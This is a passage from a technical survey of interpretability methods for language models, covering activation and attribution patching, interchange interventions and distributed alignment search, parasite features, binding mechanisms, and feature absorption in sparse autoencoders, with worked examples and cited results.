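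They tested a well-known account of how models continue repeated text, such as the song lyric "I missed you so bad I missed you so". According to this account, one head labels each word with the word before it. A second head then finds the word labelled "so", which is "bad", and predicts it again. In a small two-layer model, the routes in this account explained only 28 per cent of the effect of the heads that make the prediction. Adding routes in which other heads process the same words raised this to 49 per cent, so finding the right heads apparently leaves much of the information passing between them unexplained.

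### Estimating patches instead of running them

Patching k components on n pairs of prompts takes about n × k runs of the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a single prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient ∂m/∂a, which is how quickly the output measure m would change with a small change in each activation a. The estimated effect of replacing the original activation with the edited one is

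(a(x′) − a(x)) × ∂m/∂a.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the same formula to the connections between components.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, and it can be badly wrong when the output doesn't. Suppose the log-odds are 1 + 2/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and that a is 6 with the lamp and −6 without it. The log-odds are then about 3.0 and 1.0, as before, so the true effect is −1.99. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 6, where its gradient is 0.0049. Multiplying this by the change of −12 gives an estimate of −0.06, which would make the component look irrelevant.

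Kramár and colleagues found that this failure happens when an attention head is already giving nearly all its attention to one token. They fix it by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the layers after it. Another failure occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10, but a 10 per cent error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 shrinks the estimate to 0.01. To expose these cases, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero. They then run real patches on the components with the largest estimates.

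Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with the effects of real patches for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. To correct the estimates, they add a term for the curvature of the output, which takes a second backward pass. They can also split the change in the activation into several smaller steps and correct each one.

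| Model and task | Gradient only | With curvature | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the "Mary and John" task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, the "Mary and John" task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The single correction overshot in Pythia-410M and hardly helped for facts in Gemma. In the invented example with the flat curve, the curvature term moves the estimate from −0.06 to −0.41, still far from the actual value of −1.99.

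Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take a more practical approach. They run real patches on a sample of components, calculate the median error of the estimates, and shift all the remaining estimates by that amount. For single prompts in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Errors also tend to recur for the same component from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues used errors learned from earlier prompts to cut the error in components' average effects on factual recall by 75 to 79 per cent, on a kind of task where the curvature correction did little. Learning the errors is worth the extra computation only for studies of thousands of prompts.

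### Random noise or a controlled swap

Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the first. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to study how GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they added large random numbers to the vectors that represent the words "The Eiffel Tower", then restored the original activations in different parts of the model to see which brought back the answer "Paris". They concluded that the model retrieves facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately.

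Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with a controlled swap, replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. The peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap, where it hardly stood out. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once. With noise, this produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of those layers' separate effects, so part of the original peak may come from an interaction between layers.

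The "Mary and John" task suggests why noise and swaps give different results. Normally, the three heads that copy names put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", these heads attended to "John", which was now the correct answer. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the four heads that steer these name-copying heads undid the whole effect of the swap (1.04) but only half the effect of the noise (0.49). The same four heads were restored in both experiments, so the noise probably also did damage elsewhere.

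In some arithmetic tasks, however, Zhang and Nanda found a more concentrated effect with swaps than with noise. They recommend swaps because the edited prompt is still an ordinary sentence. The amount of noise also needs careful choice. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

Researchers who use a swap must also choose which words to change. Changing the second "John" revealed only one of the three name-copying heads, whereas changing "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all three with almost every method. This is the same problem as with Merkel and Biden, and it is a good reason to use several different edits.

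Controlled swaps are harder to find for images. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) studied BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers paired photographs whose labels differed in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked the model to choose between the two descriptions. With these pairs, restoring MLP layers had the largest effects in the early and middle layers. When they added random noise to the image instead, only the last MLP layer stood out.

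The photographs in a pair also have different backgrounds, which is a serious off-target change. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that such models are insensitive to minor differences in context. They also had an image generator repaint one part of a photograph, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. These pairs gave very similar maps in BLIP, which is better evidence. They also prefer photograph pairs because the results agree with earlier studies that stress the middle layers, but this agreement is weaker evidence because nobody knows which layers matter in these models.

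### When the two texts differ in length

Zhang and Nanda's swaps keep the number of tokens the same. Deleting the lamp sentence moves every later word to an earlier position, so copying activations by position would overwrite those for "dog" with those for "lit".

This problem arises in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, whenever it compares two replies of different lengths. The library cuts the saved activations to the length of the other text and copies them over the positions that both texts have. In most language models, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the activations are identical up to the first word that differs. Copying them therefore has no effect before that word and pairs unrelated words after it.

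One alternative is to match the tokens by hand, so that "dog" at position 16 supplies the activations for "dog" at position 8. The words of the lamp sentence have no match, but the experimenter can still find out which later words carry information about the lamp. However, activations may also depend on a word's position, and copying them copies the effects of position too. To measure these effects, the experimenter can make a sham edit by putting the sentence about the box where the lamp sentence was, deleting it, and copying the matched activations in the same way. Any effect on the answer then comes mostly from the shift in position.

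Patching only at the last token of the question, where the network computes its answer, is simpler. Information about the lamp has to reach this token, whatever route it takes. If restoring the token's activation after layer 10 recovers 0.1 of the effect and restoring it after layer 20 recovers 0.9 (invented figures), most of the information arrives between those layers. Restoring it after the last layer always recovers the full effect, so that result is uninformative. Golovanevsky and colleagues did something similar when they changed the image and copied activations at the words of the question, which were the same in both runs.

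The experimenter can also delete the lamp's tokens and keep the original position numbers for the rest, much as Jain and colleagues left out parts of an image in a vision transformer. But a text that jumps from position 6 to position 15 is unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and Nanda accept random noise as a fallback when tokens can't be aligned, though noise has the drawbacks described above.

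Replacing the lamp sentence with the clay jug sentence seems better for most purposes because all later tokens keep their positions if the two sentences have the same number of tokens. Repeating the comparison with a vase or a plate would show whether the jug itself matters.

### Causes that patching misses

Even with perfectly matched inputs, patching can miss components that contribute to the output. Wang and colleagues found this when they disabled all three heads that copy names. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads and suggest that GPT-2 developed them because its training procedure randomly switched off parts of the network.

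Mueller distinguishes backups from causes that act at the same time, like the lamp and the candle. A backup head is like the later of two rocks to reach a bottle. The first rock breaks the bottle, so the later one does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had the first one missed.

A common remedy is to patch in both directions, which Mueller, Heimersheim and Nanda all recommend. As the earlier table shows, this works when either of two active components is enough, because restoring one of them recovers the whole effect. It doesn't work for a pure backup head, which does nothing in the original run because the main head is working, and nothing in the edited run because the information is missing. Copying its activation in either direction therefore changes nothing. To find it, the experimenter has to disable the main head first, as Wang and colleagues did.

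Mueller also objects that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of steps. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. In a network, component A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while patching A leaves the output unchanged because A also sets off something that cancels the effect of B. Researchers who keep only the components that change the output will then leave out A and won't know what controls B.

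Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. Earlier work had found an SAE latent that responds to sequences and promotes the next item, but the published diagram showed nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis using the latent's own activation as the output measure. This revealed a chain that runs from latents for particular numbers to latents for lists of numbers, and then to latents for increasing sequences. The analysis also found latents for citations, which probably reflect the sample of texts more than they reflect counting.

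Defenders of patching can reply that the effects of components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. Mueller accepts this, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a large language model to contain truly simultaneous redundant causes, although backup components were already known. Defenders can also reply that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. Mueller answers that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would follow a pattern and bias the whole picture.

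The improved estimates from 2026 don't settle this dispute, because they approximate patches to one component at a time. With the curvature correction, Zhang and Wang recovered all 20 of the top attention heads for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, against 95 per cent without it. But they scored the estimates against a list made by actually patching each head separately, so a method could score 100 per cent and still miss every pure backup. They note that the number of calculations needed to account for pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee accurate estimates for several changed together.

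Testing groups of components is harder but more informative. Wang and colleagues removed the same group of heads from the full model and from their 26-head explanation, then compared how well the two performed. If the explanation is complete, performance should drop by the same amount in both. It did when the groups were random or consisted of heads with the same function. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging groups, they found some that left the two 3.09 apart in log-odds, compared with the intact model's average of 3.56. The explanation therefore still lacked something that the full model could use when those heads were removed.

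## Whether a factor has a definite place in the network

Patching copies everything a component contains. If restoring the activation at the word "table" brings back the answer "yes", that activation might represent the lamp, the brightness of the room or the finished answer. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a hypothesis about the steps between the text and the answer, and a way to change one step without changing the others.

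### Swapping one variable between two texts

Suppose the question is now "Could Ann read a newspaper here?", and the text also mentions whether Ann has her glasses. One hypothesis is that the network works out two facts and then combines them:

- light = there is a lit lamp or a lit candle,
- sight = Ann has her glasses,
- answer = "yes" if light and sight are both true, otherwise "no".

These three lines are a causal model of the task, with light and sight as intermediate variables. In one text, the lamp is lit but Ann has lost her glasses. In another, the cellar is dark but Ann has her glasses. The answer to both is "no". But putting the second text's value of sight into the first makes both variables true, so the causal model gives "yes".

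An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network. The experimenter runs the network on the second text (the source), copies the activations that supposedly represent sight into the run on the first text (the base), and checks whether the answer changes to "yes". This test is demanding because neither text produces a "yes" by itself. If the copied activations represented the final answer instead of sight, the answer would stay "no".

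*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to test completely. The input is two pairs of shapes in a row, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The output should be "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The causal model checks whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then compares the results. In the base input "pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square", only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". In the source input "square, pentagon, triangle, triangle", the second pair matches, and moving this value of Y₂ into the base changes the output to "true".

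They built a network by hand for this task, with four neurons in the first layer for Y₁ and four others for Y₂. With 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. The network and the causal model agree on all of them.

When the two agree on every permitted intervention, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks seldom agree perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

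accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts) / (all swaps tested).

For a question with two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50 per cent. The score also depends on which texts the experimenter swaps between.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a causal model can match under corresponding interventions without any indication of where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires a separate, non-overlapping group of neurons for each variable. The handmade network meets this definition, but a trained network that mixes many concepts in each neuron probably won't.

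### Learning where to make the swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed, looks for directions instead of neurons. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token and the number k of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation R, a change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles. It converts the activations a into new coordinates Ra.
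3. Pick a base and a source, and run the network on both. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Use the causal model to work out what the answer should be after this swap, and adjust R slightly to make that answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the accuracy on pairs that were not in the training set.

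If k = 1 and r is the first of the new axes, the swap turns the base activations a_b into

a′ = a_b + (r·a_s − r·a_b) r,

where a_s is the source's activations. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, the base has activations (1, 2), the source has (4, 1), and r is (0.6, 0.8). The base's position along r is 2.2 and the source's is 3.2. The swap gives (1.6, 2.8), which has the source's position along r and the base's position in the perpendicular direction. Copying either neuron alone would have changed both positions.

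Geiger and colleagues note that nobody can tell from its weights whether a network trained on the shape task compares the pairs separately. But DAS found a rotation under which it does.

Karvonen and Marks, who removed race and gender from hiring decisions, calculated their directions from average activations. DAS instead searches for a direction where the swap produces the right output. This makes it better at finding directions that affect the output, but a high score may reflect the search's ability to find a way to produce the right output, even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

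### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can only turn the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any reversible function, including one that bends and folds the space of activations. They proved that it can then match almost any network to almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

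- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because a flexible enough function can act as a lookup table. Since the activations identify the exact text, the function can look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that text and store it in its own coordinate. After the swap, the reverse function has to return an activation that leads to the required answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Two algorithms that solve the task in quite different steps would both score 100 per cent, so the score would not help in choosing between them.

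The theorem shows only that such a function exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn one from examples. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as the function. On a version of the shape task that used lists of numbers instead of shapes, they scored over 80 per cent on a small, untrained network with random weights.

They then tested language models on completing sentences about two people, such as Mary and John. Their causal model had one variable, for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Before any training, Pythia networks of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, could be matched perfectly to this causal model. The two smallest networks never learn the task, but they could still be matched to the causal model after training, though less accurately. These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained network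 violates the theorem's last assumption.

The choice of function also changes where a variable appears to be located. In the network trained on the shape task, the flexible function gave nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, while rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first two. From the rotation results alone, the comparisons would seem to have a definite place in the early layers.

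A network may represent some variables nonlinearly, and a search limited to rotations would miss them, but a search that allows any nonlinear map will find every variable everywhere in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a dilemma, and their experiments suggest some ways to make the test informative again.

The simplest restriction is to allow only rotations. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task at about training step 3,000. The score with rotations rose roughly as the model improved, while the most flexible function scored close to 100 per cent throughout training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues feel that this favours rotations, but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even rotations may learn part of the task themselves.

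Another remedy is to test on a different kind of input. The flexible function's accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in training. A variable that the network really uses should work with any name, but a lookup table has no entries for new ones. I think a test on new names is worth including because it takes very little effort. An untrained copy of the network is also easy to test, and its score provides a baseline that the trained network should clearly beat.

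It is uncertain how much rotations miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence for non-linear representations in neural networks generally.

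### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the search to linear functions rules out the lookup table but leaves a subtler problem. Suppose one neuron encodes the gender of a sentence's subject, with a value of −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. A second neuron determines the verb: "are" if its value is positive and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so the activations are (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman".

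Swapping the position along the diagonal between the two neurons, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, gives (0, 2), so the verb becomes "are". This makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although gender has no effect on the verb in this network. The misleading result occurs because a swap along the diagonal uses a difference in one neuron to change the other.

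In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a parasite feature and report one in a real model, Pythia-1b. They searched for a variable that made the verb singular after "man" and plural after "woman", a rule that English doesn't have. Rotations alone had some effect, but a rotation followed by a linear stretching of just two coordinates had a strong effect. They also proved that parasite features can arise with rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

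A parasite can also look like a sensible step, such as carrying a one in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to more than 9, so a person carries a one. In 18 + 11 = 29, there is nothing to carry. If a model has a variable for carrying, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found two dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B that allowed this swap. But when they removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy on such sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1. They could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying would not explain.

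The small drop isn't conclusive, because other components can compensate for a missing one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. A map of the two dimensions gives a second check. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to points across this plane and recorded the output at each. For the real English rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, activations from the unedited prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. For both parasites, activations from the unedited prompts lay together in an area where the output didn't change, and the swap moved them out of it.

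Researchers disagree about how much to worry. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which a swap combines a direction that doesn't affect later layers with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so this alone doesn't discredit a result. Their reply is a fair defence of particular results, but it doesn't justify relying on the accuracy score alone, since the carrying example would have passed that test.

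### The case against definite places

All these methods assume that a factor has a definite place in the network. The LessWrong user tailcalled doubts this, arguing that training adjusts the weights slightly in response to each text, so a thing that shaped many texts leaves many small traces all over the network. Together, these traces may still let the network's output track the thing reliably. On this view, the connection between the thing and the output can be simple even though nothing simple inside the network represents the thing.

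An interchange intervention can test whether a factor works through many independent traces. If it does, swapping a few dimensions at one token should change little, because the other traces remain.

tailcalled's remarks about objects in realistic tasks add two more specific predictions: nobody will identify such an object within a single token, and a small number of dimensions won't capture its many forms.

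One commenter on LessWrong replied that the right description of the weights need not match any neuron or layer. DAS applies the same idea to activations, and rotations often work there, which gives the idea some support. But the reply needs a limit on which descriptions count, because the theorem about flexible maps shows that if any reversible description is allowed, a suitable one nearly always exists and we learn nothing from its existence. tailcalled answered instead that much of what a language model does depends on feeding its own words back in, and that interpretability research rarely includes that loop.

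The commenter who expected a single shared representation of a king accepted tailcalled's argument as it applied to weights but not to activations. A king's role matters when farmers meet bandits and hardly matters when the tide comes in, so a network benefits from activations that distinguish these situations. This argument about efficiency is plausible, but GPT-2's backup heads show that training can also produce redundant copies. A third commenter thought the question less important, since neuroscientists learn about brains without expecting to find each thought in a single cell.

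### How models keep track of which object has which property

Research on binding offers a way to test these predictions. After reading "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to connect each object with its colour, which is always at a different token. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) found that models do this by adding the same binding ID to the activations at an object and at its property. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that these IDs occupy few dimensions and carry over from one task to another. That counts against tailcalled's prediction about dimensions, at least for simple sentences.

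Prakash and colleagues (2025) extended this work to beliefs. In one of the stories they gave Llama-3-70B, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model marks each character, object and drink with its place in the order, again in a few dimensions. When a question mentions Bob and the jar, attention uses their marks to find the token with matching marks and retrieve "beer". Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. A separate lookback deals with whether one character can see what another does.

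The evidence for lookbacks weakens tailcalled's prediction about tokens. The fact that Bob's jar contains beer involves three words in different places, yet the model collects the information it needs at one of them. But in *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out that the lookback study and Feng and Steinhardt's used only two or three groups of words at a time.

They tried lists of up to 20 groups. A short version of their test uses the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" with the question of what Tim loves. The source text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the source into the base. The new answer shows what the copied activations contained:

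| If the activations contain | The answer becomes |
|---|---|
| the position of the right group (second) | jam |
| the name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| a pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| nothing relevant | tea |

If the activations already contained the finished answer, the result would also be "pie". To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base. Copying the activations then failed to produce "cod", as expected if they contained a pointer to a word that isn't in the base. Copying them one layer later did produce "cod", so by then the model had retrieved the answer.

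When the right group was near the beginning or end of a list of 20, position almost alone determined the answer. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and much of the influence came from the name and the pointer. A formula that combined all three predicted the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all the answers as equally likely. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

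tailcalled was therefore right to distrust simple tasks, since an explanation based on two or three groups fails on 20. But the longer lists don't show a diffuse scatter of traces either. In Gemma-2-2b, the information needed to find the answer gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18, and three signals account for nearly all of its effect. The experiment leaves the prediction about dimensions open, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the whole activation rather than a few directions within it.

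Adding filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, made the name less important and the position less precise. The positional signal almost disappeared for groups in the first half of the text, except the very first. A factor may therefore have a clear place in the network for a short prompt but not for a long one.

### One switch for paintings, beliefs and memories

Steele and colleagues tested how few dimensions are enough. A typical text describes a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, then mentions the cup again. In other texts, the second colour comes from a dream, a film, a belief, the past or a hypothetical situation. The model has to keep both colours and use the one that fits the context. Steele and colleagues propose that it stores the colour in one set of dimensions (the value slot) and selects the context with another (the router).

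They used DAS to find the router in Qwen2.5-3B and measured how often a swap changed the answer to the colour from the other context:

| Dimensions swapped | Answers changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 58% |
| 1, calculated from average activations | 58% |
| 1, learned by DAS | 88% |
| 2, learned by DAS | 97% |
| 4, learned by DAS | 100% |

The random direction does surprisingly well, so DAS improves on it by less than the final figure suggests. Still, four dimensions at one token are enough to fully control which colour the model uses. That shouldn't happen if the context worked through many independent traces.

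Next, they trained the router on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. They scored the result as

(success on other contexts − success with random dimensions) / (success on the same context − success with random dimensions),

and decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. In Qwen and Falcon3, some of the separate runs fell below 0.7, so "shared" is a fair description but not a precise one. Routers trained on paintings transferred least well.

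A few directions control both a belief and a memory, though the two have little in common as things in the world. This is the strongest evidence here against the prediction that varied things need many dimensions. A direction that distinguished films from reality also worked across hair, wealth, height and other properties, and it carried over from people to objects almost perfectly.

Other results from the same work support tailcalled's view. One experiment gave Qwen the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Dimensions trained to change the reported colour always did so, but never changed the person who received the object. Dimensions trained to change the person also always did so, but changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model uses different dimensions to report a colour and to reason with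 it. Alternatively, the model may already have applied the rule, so that the second set of dimensions held the person rather than the colour. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the person in 49 per cent of cases.

The colours also aren't neatly stored at their objects' tokens. In texts with a cup and a bowl, a classifier could read the cup's colours from the activations at "cup" only slightly better than the bowl's (by 7 percentage points in Qwen). This advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to retrieve the colour from the original sentence when needed, as in a lookback, so the object has no permanent place at the later token.

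A combined context, such as what Alice used to believe, needs new dimensions. In several larger models, a router trained on Alice's current beliefs had no effect on her past beliefs, although the two shared most of the value slot. If every new combination needs its own router, the total number of dimensions could grow quickly, even though each router is small.

Steele and colleagues knew about the theorem on flexible maps and address it by using only rotations, comparing with random dimensions and testing on new contexts. Their work appeared four months before *Parasite Features*, and these checks don't fully rule out a parasite. A direction that distinguishes reality from all other contexts, combined with one that steers the answer, might also transfer between contexts. One control makes a simple version of this less likely. When the source and base had different colours, the swap mostly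 produced the right colour from the base, and produced the source's colour in at most 13 per cent of cases, so it evidently moved information about which context to use, not just a colour.

The layer where the swap was made also matters. In Qwen, the swap was at layer 34 of 36, after the attention heads in layers 31 to 33 that do most to write the colour to the output. In Falcon3, it was at layer 13, well before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21. The Falcon3 result is therefore better evidence that the router has a place in the middle of the computation, even though its transfer score was the lowest.

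All these texts are short and follow templates. Steele and colleagues tried four wordings for each kind of context, and a classifier could still identify the second colour between 69 and 84 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by guessing. But a sentence that names an object and its colour is much easier to locate than the lamp in a long story, which might appear as a glow under a door in one paragraph and a smell of paraffin in another. To test tailcalled's predictions on such an object, an experimenter could train a swap on scenes lit by a lamp and apply it to scenes lit by a lantern, a candle or a bulb that nobody mentions by name.

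## How the approach compares with decomposing activations

Someone who trains a swap on lamps and tests it on lanterns has already guessed that light matters. An SAE doesn't need this guess, because it learns its dictionary of directions from unlabelled text. To compare the two approaches, researchers choose tasks where a known factor determines the right answer and check how well an SAE's latents capture that factor.

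### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues made such a comparison in the spelling study that prompted the exchange on LessWrong. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, "dog has the first letter:". For each letter, they trained a probe to detect words starting with it from the activations at the word itself, using 80 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on this model, for the latent whose direction best matched each probe.

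A latent can fail as a detector of words that start with S by being active on other words or by being inactive on words that do start with S. Precision is the share of its activations that are correct, and recall is the share of S words on which it is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. SAEs that allow few latents to be active at once tended to have high precision and low recall, and those that allow many had low precision and high recall.

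One latent in layer 3 seems to detect words that start with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81, though either its precision or its recall could be as low as 0.68. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Another latent, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's as the first latent's is, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

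Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution matters by setting latents to zero. For "short", removing the "short" latent had a far larger effect on the model's preference for "S" than removing any other latent. After they took out the part of that latent's direction that lies along the probe's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

They call this feature absorption, and it results from how SAEs are trained. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present with strength 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each needs two scores of 1, so the penalty on the total size of the scores is 2. A single latent that points diagonally between the two directions rebuilds the same activation equally accurately with a score of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Since the word "short" always starts with S, this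 latent never adds the "starts with S" direction where it doesn't belong.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it merged them as in the example. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including some on Qwen and Llama models, and it was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

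The gap is in the dictionary, not the model, which can spell "short" correctly. The inactive latent therefore doesn't show that the network treats "short" differently from other S words. A researcher could make the same mistake in the cellar example, because every lamp is a light source. If a "lamp" latent has absorbed the direction for light, a researcher who watches only the "light source" latent will see no change when the lamp is deleted, even though the model's answer changes.

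The study compares latents with labels rather than controlled edits, because changing the first letter of "short" changes the word. Spelling is also an especially hard case for SAEs because a word's first letter never varies, so the latent for that word can absorb it. Absorption may be rarer for concepts that are less tightly linked than a word and its first letter.

### A dictionary built from known attributes

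A probe is an awkward standard for judging an SAE because it is a different kind of object. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead compares SAEs with a dictionary built by hand. The comparison uses GPT-2 and the "Mary and John" task, in which three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once (the right answer), the name that appears twice, and the order of the two names.

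The dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. For example, the direction for "the answer is Mary" is

u(Mary) = (average activation over sentences whose answer is Mary) − (average activation over all sentences).

The researchers rebuild an activation by adding the overall average and the three directions that apply to the sentence. They subtract u(Mary) and add u(Alex) to change the answer from Mary to Alex inside the network. The method requires no training, but it requires knowing the right attributes. They took the attributes from an earlier study of the same task by Wang and colleagues, and the alternatives they tried did no better.

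Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary and various SAEs in three ways, starting with how well they approximated the model's activations. They replaced the activations of groups of attention heads with rebuilt ones and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. In the intact model, this preference averaged about 3.3 in log-odds. They also kept only the average activation and whatever the dictionary had failed to rebuild, to check that nothing useful was left over. The hand-built dictionary and SAEs trained on sentences from this task did well on both checks, but SAEs trained on ordinary web text did not.

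For control, they tried to change one attribute by removing one SAE latent and adding another, the same number of changes as with the hand-built dictionary. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same word as it did with activations from a real sentence with the new attribute. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE could otherwise succeed by overwriting the whole activation. The standard SAEs did much worse than the hand-built dictionary, but two newer designs were competitive when trained on the task's sentences.

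Control also varied between tasks. One task used sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Swapping just two latents gave the intended prediction 90 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent with no change. In another task, a very small model read a story about a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport. Changing the animal with hand-built directions made the new animal the model's top choice among animals in 73 per cent of cases, close to the 77 per cent from copying the whole activation. Changing up to eight SAE latents worked less well than using the hand-built directions. These SAEs were trained on the model's own training text, not on the task.

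That pattern weakens the case for the SAEs that did well. The sentences about Mary and John follow a few templates and differ mainly in the names and their order. An SAE trained on these sentences uses no labels, but someone has already chosen which factors vary.

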